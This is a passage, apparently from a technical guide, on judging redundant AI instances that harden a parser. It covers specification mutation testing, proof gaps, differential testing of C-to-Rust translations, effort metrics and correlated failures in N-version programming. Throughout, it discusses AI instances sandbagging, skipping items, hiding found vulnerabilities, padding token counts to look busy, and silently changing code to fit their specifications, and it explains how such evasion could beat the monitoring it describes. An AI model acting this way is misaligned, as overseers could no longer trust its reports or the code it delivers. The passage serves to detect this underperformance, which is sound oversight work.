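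Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, built such a tool, which makes 40 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or swapping one comparison for another. In one example, a function should return the elements two lists have in common. After they deleted the lines that add an element to the result, the function always returned an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it. They ran the tool on 794 programs, examined by hand 284 of the faulty versions that Dafny accepted, and found five weak specifications. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) similarly rates postconditions by how many defective programs they distinguish from correct ones.

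To compare instances fairly, the organiser should use the same faults for all of them. C's code meets all three specifications, so it is a good place to insert them:

| Fault inserted into C's code | A's specification | B's specification | C's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the bounds check | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Let the sum in the bounds check wrap around | rejects | accepts | rejects |
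| Refuse a chunk that ends at the end of the buffer | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Always return an error | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Return bytes from one position too far along | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Faults rejected | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A and B get the same score, but A misses faults that would make the parser useless, while B misses the two that an attacker could exploit. The organiser should keep the whole grid, because the totals don't show this difference.

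Some changes, such as making the same bounds check twice, don't affect what the code does, so every specification will accept them, however strong it is. Silva and colleagues looked at 324 functions for which they had a mutation score but no firmer evidence. Of the 72 with strong specifications, 61 had at least one change that the specification didn't reject. Twenty-one weak specifications rejected every change.

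Silva and colleagues got firmer evidence for 3,570 of 3,910 functions, using two automatic methods. To show that a specification is weak, they run the original and the surviving version on up to 200 inputs and look for one where the outputs differ. Anyone can recheck the result by running both programs on that input. To show that a specification is strong, they use Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must return the same output. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each input. The median time was 35 seconds to show that a specification was weak and 2.6 seconds to show that one was strong.

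Replacing the entire function with one that returns a default value, such as zero or an empty list, is a very crude fault, but it exposed 69% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample of benchmark problems. Specifications for real software may fail in less obvious ways, but this test takes so little effort that it can be run first.

### Counting the gaps in a proof

A strong specification is worth little if the proof assumes the hard part. The organiser should count at least these gaps for each instance:

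| Gap | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed lemma | The proof relies on a claim that nobody proved | "assume" statements and added axioms |
| Unfinished proof | A placeholder stands where a step should be | "sorry" in Lean, and the checker's warnings |
| Trusted function | The checker takes the function's specification as true | Functions with no body or with checking switched off |
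| Unsafe block | The compiler no longer guarantees memory safety there | The "unsafe" keyword in Rust |
| Deleted test | A failure that the old test would catch stays hidden | The original test suite, run on the new code |

Silva and colleagues' validator shows how to automate much of this. It lets the proof writer fill in only marked regions and requires the rest of the file to match the original byte for byte. Such a rule is useful because a model that specifies existing code may silently change the code to fit its specification (*Spec-Harness*, 2026). The validator also rejects unproved assumptions and functions that the checker would have to trust. For proofs that a specification is strong, it then adds a false statement at the end and runs Dafny again. If Dafny proves that statement, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof is worthless.

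Checking tools can have gaps too. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined eleven systems that use AI to translate C into Rust. One of them, VERT, used a tool meant to show that the Rust code and a reference copy of the C code agree on a limited range of inputs. As released, the check gave 12 to the Rust code and 0 or 1 to the copy, so it could never reach the line that compares the results. None of the 90 passes in VERT's records had reached that line, and 21 of them were for translations that Hassnain found defective.

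Another system, His2Trans, tested one translated library with 14 of its own tests instead of the project's. None of the 14 called a function that appends a limited number of characters to a buffer. The Rust version of that function ignored the limit and failed the project's own test. In a third system, SACTOR, a test printed that it had failed but ended with the code for success, and the check used only that code. None of these cases suggests that a model was hiding anything, but an instance trying to hide skipped work could use the same gaps. The organiser should therefore run the original tests on every version and run the checks on some code known to be wrong.

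It is better to trace each gap to the item it affects, as with unsafe blocks in the coverage table, than just to count the gaps. An entire proof can depend on one assumed lemma, while 20 unsafe blocks may all be harmless calls to a C library. If A assumed a lemma that C proved, the organiser knows that a proof was possible, though A may still have tried and failed.

### How often AI models write weak specifications

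To judge a weak specification from A, the organiser needs to know how often models write weak specifications by accident. Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 attempts by five models at 762 Rust tasks. Verus accepted about half. Of the 7,081 accepted attempts that they could evaluate, only 42.3% passed all three further checks, which looked for empty specifications, ran test cases and compared each specification with the reference. Verus proved about 47% equivalent to the reference.

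Wang and colleagues flagged only 104 of the 7,081 specifications as empty, meaning that the precondition excluded every input or the postcondition allowed every output. *Re:Form* (2025) similarly found trivial specifications in only four of 115 failed Dafny programs from a small model. Another 60 had weak specifications, and 51 had specifications that Dafny could not verify. An organiser should therefore expect specifications that look reasonable but cover only part of the behaviour.

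Silva and colleagues found 3,323 of their 3,910 specifications to be weak. This is poor evidence of how often models write weak specifications by accident, because most came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a model for a strong one and a weak one for each problem. Better evidence comes from the benchmark's files with a single function, where 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. In a smaller collection, human annotators had labelled 19 weak specifications as strong, so reading a specification is not a reliable way to judge it.

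Agarwal and colleagues tested newer models on 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Each model had up to $2.50 and 75 minutes to write a specification for each problem. The test cases included inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. The results depend heavily on including cases that a specification should reject, and without them GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored about 77%.

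GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. So a model can solve a problem well and still specify it badly without any bad intent. A weak specification alongside excellent code is not, on its own, good evidence that A was skipping work. As with coverage, it is fairer to compare A's specification with those from other runs of the same model on the same task.

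The number of accepted proofs is a poor measure of how well an instance worked. In Wang and colleagues' study, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's attempts than of Llama 4 Maverick's, but the two models did not clearly differ in how many of their specifications were correct. An organiser who ranked instances by accepted proofs could favour whichever made the claims that were easiest to prove.

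Another model can read the specifications, but it will miss some errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong. *claimcheck* (2026) splits the check into two model calls. The first describes in plain English what the specification guarantees, without having seen the requirement. The second compares that description with the requirement. The method did worse when the second call could also see the specification. An organiser could use this method when all the instances agree and the cross-check therefore flags nothing.

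### Comparing rewrites with the original and with each other

A rewrite or migration can be compared with the old program through differential testing, which means running both programs on the same inputs and looking for differences in behavior. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a common way to do this for translations from C to Rust. A program called a fuzzer generates inputs until the two versions behave differently or time runs out. If time runs out, the system counts the translation as a success, although this doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent.

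Hassnain's results show how much such checks can miss. All eleven systems released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the defective translations. In 81 of those, the check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would expose the defect. For example, VERT's check accepted a faulty translation of a short arithmetic function. For an input of 3, the translation returned 9, but the C code returns 15.

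Methods that look more thorough have the same problem if they check too little of the code's behavior. *RustAssure* (2025) treats the inputs as unknowns and explores the paths that the C and Rust code can take. It found between 71% and 80% of translations equivalent, depending on the model. Hassnain tested a table-reading library that came with RustAssure and found that the Rust version could no longer distinguish an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks. The C code reports this difference by calling another function, and RustAssure's check had replaced such calls with stand-ins.

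Having several versions makes differential testing more useful. Any input that exposes a defect in version A can be added to a shared pool and run on B, C and D. If only A's output differs from the original's, the defect is probably in A. If two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them differs from the original, even if nobody has yet managed to run the original on that input.

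The organiser also needs to know how well the test inputs expose bugs. Hassnain planted bugs in code that agreed with the original and measured the share that the test inputs exposed, which ranged from 20% for one system to 91% for another. In the system with the 20% result, most of the missed bugs were in code that the inputs never ran. If the organiser's inputs expose only 20% of planted bugs, four versions that agree on every input could still differ in many other places.

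Equivalence checking tries to prove that two pieces of code give the same result on every input. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of it on AI-written code. GPT-4o wrote 20 alternative versions of each of 30 C functions, ten in C and ten in Go. The aim was to have several versions of each function as protection against compiler bugs. If a version compiled by itself and within its project, and then passed the project's tests, a tool called Alive2 compared it with the original in a low-level form that both languages compile to. Of the 600 versions, 455 passed the tests, and Alive2 proved 170 equivalent (the paper's introduction gives 234). Some of the rest were wrong. One version of a cryptographic function passed all the tests but gave a different answer from the original for the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936. Others may have been right but too hard for Alive2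 to prove within its limits. The functions were also much easier to check than a whole parser would be, since each had at most 34 lines, no side effects and no calls to other functions.

### When every version copies the original's bug

Comparing a rewrite with the original can only show that it behaves like the original. Suppose the old parser accepts chunks with a wrong checksum, a number meant to reveal damaged data. If all four instances reproduce this bug, differential testing finds no difference between the versions, and an equivalence checker could even prove that they behave the same. If only instance C fixes the bug, its version differs from the others and would lose a majority vote.

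In 12 of the 160 defects Hassnain counted, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the original C code. In one of the 12, the Rust was right and the C was wrong, but it still counted as a defect because the study treated the C code as the standard. An organiser whose aim is hardening should send such differences to a reviewer instead of counting them against the instance.

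Memory errors are a further difficulty because the C standard does not define what happens after a program writes past the end of a buffer, so a rewrite has no correct behaviour to match. Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C code passed checks for undefined behaviour under two compilers and gave the same results at several optimisation levels. This is a fair rule for judging a translation, but it excludes the malicious files that hardening is supposed to deal with. If such a file makes the old parser overwrite memory, A might reject it with an error while D halts the whole program, and neither can be faulted for differing from the original.

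For those files, the organiser can compare the versions with each other and with the specification. The specification requires a clean rejection here, so D fails. The specification has to come from a source other than the old code, such as the published standard for the file format. If an instance derived the specification from the old parser, it may contain the same wrong checksum rule, and the checker will accept a proof that the new parser follows that rule.

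## Comparing effort

Suppose A and B both leave the same memory access open. The delivered code is equally bad in both versions, but the logs may differ. A tried 40 proofs before giving up, while B never opened the file. The system around the instances can count such work in several ways, and each count misses something:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The fragments of text that a model reads and writes | Whether the text was any use. Models also split text differently, so counts from two families aren't directly comparable |
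| Tool calls | Requests to run a command or open a file | The size of each request, since one call can run a single test or 500 |
| Files opened | The code that the instance looked at | Whether it studied the relevant lines. A text search can also display them without opening the file |
| Tests run | How often the instance checked its code | Repeats of one test, and tests that can't fail |
| Proof attempts | Proofs sent to the checker | Planning before the first attempt, and near-copies of a failed proof |
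| Time before giving up | How long the instance stayed with an item | Waiting for a busy server or a slow compiler |

The organiser should link the counts to items where possible, because totals for the whole parser are not much use. Knowing that B put no effort into the 12 accesses in one file is more informative. Files and tests are fairly easy to link to an item, but tokens are harder because an instance can read one function while working on another.

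Even a count for one item means little by itself. Forty proof attempts may be plenty for an easy property but very few for a hard one, and the organiser often doesn't know how hard the property is.

### Why another instance's result helps

Economists know this problem from the study of pay, where an employer sees a worker's results but not the effort behind them. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that comparing workers with each other is worthwhile only for the information it provides. Competition has no value of its own in his model. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, often uses a simple equation for the result x:

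x = e + ε

Here e is effort and ε stands for everything outside the worker's control. When two instances work on the same module, part of ε is the same for both, namely the module's difficulty m. The rest is luck:

x_A = e_A + m + luck_A

x_B = e_B + m + luck_B

x_A − x_B = (e_A − e_B) + (luck_A − luck_B)

When every instance hardens the same module, the module's difficulty doesn't change the gap between their results. If tangled code means every instance secures ten fewer items, an instance that would have secured 30 secures 20, and one that would have secured 22 secures 12. The gap is still eight, so the organiser doesn't need to work out how hard the module was.

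Comparing two instances' results helps in judging effort only if one result carries information about the conditions that also affected the other. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of this research, concludes that relative evaluation is useful when results are positively correlated, as with traders who depend on the same stock index. It is useless when the correlation is zero, and when the correlation is negative it is better to reward the group. Results from instances working on the same module should usually be positively correlated. But the correlation can be negative if instances A and B share a test server, because A's heavy use may make B's tests time out and make B look idle.

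The value of the comparison also depends on how strongly the results are correlated. Suppose both results have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. When effort is equal, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is lower than the variance of a single result only if ρ is above 0.5. Subtracting ρ times the other instance's deviation from its average leaves a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²), which is never more than σ². At ρ = 0.8, the two methods leave 0.4σ² and 0.36σ². At ρ = 0.2, they leave 1.6σ² and 0.96σ², so the comparison is hardly worth making.

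Regulators of monopolies face a similar problem. A firm has little reason to cut its costs if its prices follow them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposes that the price a firm receives should depend on the costs of other identical firms, for example their average. A firm then can't raise its own price by being wasteful, and in Shleifer's model every firm cuts costs to the efficient level. The firms must be identical, or differ in ways that the regulator can observe and adjust for.

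Two runs of one model with the same tools and token budget are nearly identical. An instance from another model family may be worse at the task, which is much harder to adjust for than a smaller budget. But runs of one model are also the most likely to skip the same items.

Both theories are about incentives. Nobody pays an AI instance, but the organiser can still use the theories' reasoning to infer effort from results. Holmström explains that the best contract treats a result as evidence about effort, even though the employer in the model already knows that the worker will work hard because the contract makes it worthwhile. The organiser doesn't know whether the instances will work hard and therefore needs the evidence. Incentives would matter if a developer used the comparisons to train models, and Fleckinger and colleagues warn that relative evaluation tempts agents to slack off together.

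### Finding the outlier in a table of tokens

Suppose three instances each harden the same three modules. The table gives the tokens they used, in thousands, with the difference from the expected number in brackets:

| Instance | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (−27) | 200 (−27) | 300 (+53) | 200 |
| B | 120 (+53) | 220 (+53) | 80 (−107) | 140 |
| C | 110 (−27) | 210 (−27) | 310 (+53) | 210 |
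| Average | 110 | 210 | 230 | 183 |

The expected number allows for the fact that some instances use more tokens than others and some modules need more:

expected = instance average + module average − overall average

For B on module 3, the expected value is 140 + 230 − 183 = 187. B used 80, about 107 less than expected, which is by far the largest difference in the table.

The other eight differences result from B's low number on module 3. It lowers B's average, so B seems unusually busy on modules 1 and 2. It also lowers the average for module 3, so A and C seem unusually busy there.

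The simple method also shows less than half of B's shortfall on module 3, because the low number is included in the standard it is compared with. It is better to leave the suspicious number out, as in yardstick competition. B used 15 more than the average of A and C on modules 1 and 2. A and C averaged 305 on module 3, so B should have used about 320, and the shortfall is 240. In a table with r instances and c modules, the simple method shows only (1 − 1/r)(1 − 1/c) of a single shortfall. That is four ninths here, but it would be about 86% with ten instances and 20 modules.

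Subtraction also works only if the gap between two instances is the same on every module. If one instance always uses twice as many tokens as another, the organiser should compare the logarithms of their token counts, because logarithms turn a constant ratio into a constant difference.

Now suppose that all three instances skip the same part of module 3 and each uses 240 fewer tokens than it otherwise would:

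| Instance | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 200 (0) | 60 (0) | 120 |
| B | 120 (0) | 220 (0) | 80 (0) | 140 |
| C | 110 (0) | 210 (0) | 70 (0) | 130 |
| Average | 110 | 210 | 70 | 130 |

B used as many tokens on each module as before, but its expected number for module 3 is now 140 + 70 − 130 = 80. The module average now includes the drop, so all nine differences are zero. The table would look the same if module 3 were easy, and leaving B out of the standard doesn't help because A and C dropped by the same amount.

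To tell these cases apart, the organiser needs information from outside the instances, such as the number of dangerous accesses in each module or the tokens that similar code needed in the past. If module 3 has 30 dangerous accesses and module 2 has 15, it is odd that module 3 took a third of the tokens. This is a rough check, since one access may need a one-line fix and another a redesign, but it can detect a drop in effort that all the instances share.

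### False alarms

B's low number on module 3 may be harmless. B may have written one safe read function where A and C added 30 separate checks, or it may have fixed a shared function while working on module 2, leaving less to do in module 3. Its run may also have crashed, as some systems did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Luck strongly affects how many attempts a proof takes. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 10% chance of success, whatever happened before. An instance then needs ten attempts on average, but 10% of instances succeed on the first try, and 12% (0.9^20) need more than 20. Across a few hundred such proofs, there will be some where one honest instance needs more than 20 times as many attempts as another.

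The organiser should therefore check the result before worrying about a low token count. If B secured every access in module 3 and the fixes pass the checks, B was efficient or lucky. If B left gaps, the organiser can compare its count with those of 19 other runs of the same model, as in the test for clustered gaps.

### When effort adds to what the result shows

Holmström's lecture gives a general rule for this, the informativeness principle. An extra signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did that the existing signal doesn't. His example is insurance against burglary. Suppose the owner's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much is stolen. The insurer should then make the owner pay a fixed sum after any break-in and cover the rest, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions.

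If an instance delivers a fix with a strong specification and a checked proof, the organiser doesn't need to know whether it took 20,000 tokens or 200,000. The log is more useful when the item is still open or when an instance reports that a file contains no flaws. Unlike a reported flaw, which can come with a crashing file, a clean report gives the organiser nothing to run, so they have to find out what the instance examined.

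To illustrate how much a log might add, suppose instances leave 1,000 items open, of which they skipped 100 and honestly failed on 900. Suppose also that 80% of the skipped items and 10% of the honest failures have short logs, meaning fewer than five proof attempts. That makes 80 skipped items and 90 honest failures with short logs, so a short log raises the probability that an item was skipped from 10% to 80/170, or 47%. This is a good reason to give the item to a fresh instance, but not enough to accuse the first one of skipping it.

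A log that shows a normal amount of work is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because an instance that finds a hard vulnerability and leaves it out of its report may have worked as long as any other.

### Padding

A model that expects to be judged by its token count may pad its work, producing more tokens without doing more. An instance can reread files, repeat tests that already passed or send the checker slightly altered copies of a failed proof. Companies that pay by quantity get similar results. Holmström mentions the bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonus incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts.

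In the example with 1,000 open items, suppose instances pad their work on skipped items until only 10% of those items have short logs. Honest failures have short logs at the same rate, so a short log no longer changes the probability that an item was skipped.

Padding can also make honest instances look suspicious. If B used 560,000 tokens on module 3 instead of a normal 320,000, the module's average would rise, and A and C would each appear about 53,000 tokens below expectation.

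Counting distinct work makes padding harder. The organiser can count the different lines of code that tests ran, the tests run after a code change, and the proof attempts that got further than the one before. An instance can still fake some of this, such as by making pointless changes between tests, but the more closely a measure follows progress on the item, the more real work an instance has to do to score well. The organiser should also avoid rewarding high counts, since that would encourage padding even in a model that would not otherwise skip work.

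### Recognising underperformance from outputs

Organisers need to compare instances largely because it is hard to recognise underperformance by reading what a model writes. The best test of this so far is a set of auditing games that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, published with outside researchers in December 2025. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a blue team investigated five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the team had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger.

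The team relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the work, reports very little success with them. The sandbagging models' transcripts contained no obvious hints, and asking models to admit to sandbagging did not reliably separate the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Harmless quirks also made some honest models look suspicious. Black-box methods mostly worked in an easier trial round, although they missed one sandbagging model.

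In the second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes also improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Much hardening work is messy and open-ended, and the AI Security Institute says this training may be impractical for such tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.

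These results come from one blue team and ten models over both rounds, too few to estimate how often such methods succeed.

The games did not test redundant assignment. The blue team could compare each suspect with a weaker model that it knew to be honest, but it could not use comparisons between suspects as evidence. The researchers wanted to imitate the evaluation of a single untrusted model, and to stop the team from exploiting similarities that existed only because one group had prepared all five suspects. The blue team's failure is therefore evidence against judging a model on its outputs alone, but it does not show whether comparing several suspects would have worked better.

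Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) also found that models told to hold back could do so undetected by a monitoring model. The paper notes, however, that a model would have to hold back consistently on similar tasks, or someone cross-checking its transcripts might catch it.

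## Why separately written versions fail on the same inputs

If four instances each miss 20% of the items, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.16%. But honest instances can miss the same items without communicating, because an access that is hard for one to spot is probably hard for the others too. Researchers have argued about this independence since the 1980s, when human programmers wrote the versions, and in 2026 three groups measured it in code written by AI models.

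### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently in N-version programming (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They suspected that people solving a hard problem make the same mistakes even when they work separately, for example in handling boundary conditions.

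Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 Pascal programs from one specification. Each program reads radar points for a simple anti-missile system, checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single set would have removed the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

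Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together.

To judge whether this was too many, they needed the number of joint failures that independence predicts. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i fails. Then

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = the sum, over all versions i, of pᵢ times (1 − pⱼ) for every other version j

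The probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is 1 minus the probabilities that none fails and that exactly one fails. For a million inputs, the expected number of these shared failures is 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, but the actual number was 1,255. The students also filled in a questionnaire about which parts gave them the most trouble, and their answers were surprisingly similar.

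### The dispute over the result

The experiment drew strong criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students. About five years after first presenting the results, Knight and Leveson answered these critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected to the process, which they called casual. They said it lacked the isolation rules and communication protocols that Avizienis requires, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had described it at the time. The students had also tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only confirmed that each program was fit for the experiment. On average the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates.

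The critics also had a competing result from an experiment at UCLA, where only one pair of faults among the 82 removed before acceptance was identical in two versions. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can cause failures on the same inputs, and that nobody had measured whether the UCLA versions failed together. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes an example from a later NASA experiment. Part of each program had to detect broken sensors and exclude them from a calculation. Two versions had different errors in that part, but both errors tended to show when a sensor's status changed, so the versions failed together.

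That NASA experiment is probably the best answer to the complaint about process. Its 20 programs were written using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was in the group that analysed them. That group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and their figures suggest that extra versions still help. A single version failed with an average probability of 0.0007, while a majority vote of three failed with an average probability of 0.00004, about 17 times lower. Independent failures would have given a much lower probability still, at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, since any of three pairs can outvote the remaining version.

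The critics were partly right that the process matters. Bishop reports that in a later experiment with stricter rules and more testing, no fault occurred in more than two of the 12 versions, and an average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version. For the NASA programs, the improvement was only about fourfold, though the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply thirtyfold, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. None of these experiments showed that versions fail independently.

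### Why hard items lead to shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985. It assumes only that some inputs are harder than others, and it holds even if the programmers had no contact and no common textbook.

Let x be an input or, in hardening, an item. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on x. Two versions written separately by the same kind of programmer, or two runs of one model, each fail on x with probability θ(x). For this one x their failures are independent, so

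P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

Averaging over all x gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between items, is by definition Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction from the average failure rate alone. The second is never negative and is zero only if every item is equally hard. The same variation in difficulty made the capture-recapture estimates too low.

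Suppose a module has 100 items. An instance misses each of 90 easy ones with probability 0.05 and each of ten hard ones with probability 0.95. The average miss rate is (90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.14, so independence predicts that two instances both miss an item with probability 0.14² = 0.0196. The actual probability is (90 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.0925, almost five times as high. More instances make the gap wider:

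| Instances | All miss the item, if independent | All miss the item, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1400 | 0.1400 |
| 2 | 0.0196 | 0.0925 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0859 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0815 |

The second instance catches most of the careless misses among the easy items. Almost everything left after that is hard, so the third and fourth instances add very little. Four instances leave about eight of the 100 items open, whereas they would leave 0.04 on average if their misses were independent.

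A majority vote among three instances is more likely to fail on a hard item than one instance alone (probability 0.993 versus 0.95), because the rare instance that succeeds is usually outvoted.

### When different versions do better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all versions come from the same process and find the same items hard. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989 to versions from two different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

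P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the items that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, suppose A and B come from different model families. Each still has ten hard items and 90 easy ones, but the hard items need not be the same:

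| Hard items in common | Both miss an item |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0925 |
| 5 | 0.0520 |
| 1 | 0.0196 |
| 0 | 0.0115 |

If A and B share one hard item, they both miss the same item exactly as often as independence predicts, because chance alone would put one of A's ten hard items among B's ten. They do better than independence if they share none. The organiser therefore benefits from a second model that struggles with different items, even if its average miss rate is no lower.

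Negative correlation occurs in real programs. Bishop measured how often pairs of faults in nuclear reactor shutdown programs caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, and others far less often. In the strongly negative cases, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so the two programs were never wrong on the same input.

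### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. They used the original specification, the same number of acceptance tests and a million new inputs. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs.

The other 21 versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. If their failures were independent, at least two versions would have failed on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. This comparison understates the problem, because about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures involve one very bad version that failed on 10,469 inputs. Among the Rust versions alone, about five shared failures would be expected, and there were 419.

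Using different tools and languages often did not stop versions from failing on the same inputs. The 21 failing versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of these 121, the two versions came from different agent systems.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Two other conditions failed because the specification left open which of two ways of measuring an angle to use, and the supplied comparison function, which ignores tiny differences, gave different answers for the two.

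Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups had no failures. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Both figures somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. The one very bad version accounts for more than half of the average of 387, and the other 47 versions average about 173. Much of the drop therefore comes from outvoting that one version.

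Most of the perfect groups were also bound to be perfect. A group with at least two perfect versions can't lose a vote. With 27 perfect versions and 21 faulty ones, the number of such groups is

(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296

That leaves 7,000 groups in which at least two versions were faulty. Voting removed all failures in 1,548 of these, or 22%. In the other 5,452, at least two versions failed on the same input. All 11 admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex were perfect, so using any one of them would have been better than the average vote.

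The launch problem may also exaggerate how strongly failures correlate. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose an output is true if any one of several checks is true. An error that wrongly makes one check true then shows only when all the others are false. Call the probability of that P₀. If two versions have unrelated errors that occur with probabilities a and b, the errors show with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀. But both versions receive the same input, so the other checks are false for both at the same time, and both errors show with probability abP₀. Dividing this by the product of the two separate probabilities gives

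abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1 / P₀

If P₀ is 0.05, the versions fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, even though their errors are unrelated. The launch problem has many outputs of this kind, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. But error masking can't fully explain the 2026 results, because the agents did share the mistake about circles.

### Voting on 224 other problems

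Nogueira and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds beyond the launch problem. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

They measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

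A value of 1 means voting helped as much as it would have with independent versions, and 0 means it didn't help at all. The value was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. The share of problems solved completely rose from 0.88 with one version to 0.91 with five, while five independent versions would have reached roughly 0.95.

When all the versions came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five. All twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from more runs of the same model. The gain also depended on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, together reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Weak models tended to share failures with other weak models.

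Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Groups with mixed prompts reached an effectiveness of 0.44, compared with 0.41 for groups with the same prompt. Running one model four times and telling each instance to be creative therefore probably won't help much.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary tests. For each pair of solutions, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected if failures were independent. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But this score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, and that difference alone would raise the score to about 3.0. The correlation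 probably did rise, but by less than the scores suggest. This still matters for hardening because attackers look for edge cases.

Solutions can also share a mistake without failing on the same tests. One problem asked whether certain values in a grid were connected. Its 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Gaps that look different in a coverage table could likewise have a common cause.

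No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its solutions had passed the basic tests, and the strongest pair reached 97%. If the organiser can only combine results by voting, it may be better to run the best model once, though this doesn't apply to the union rule.

### When one success is enough

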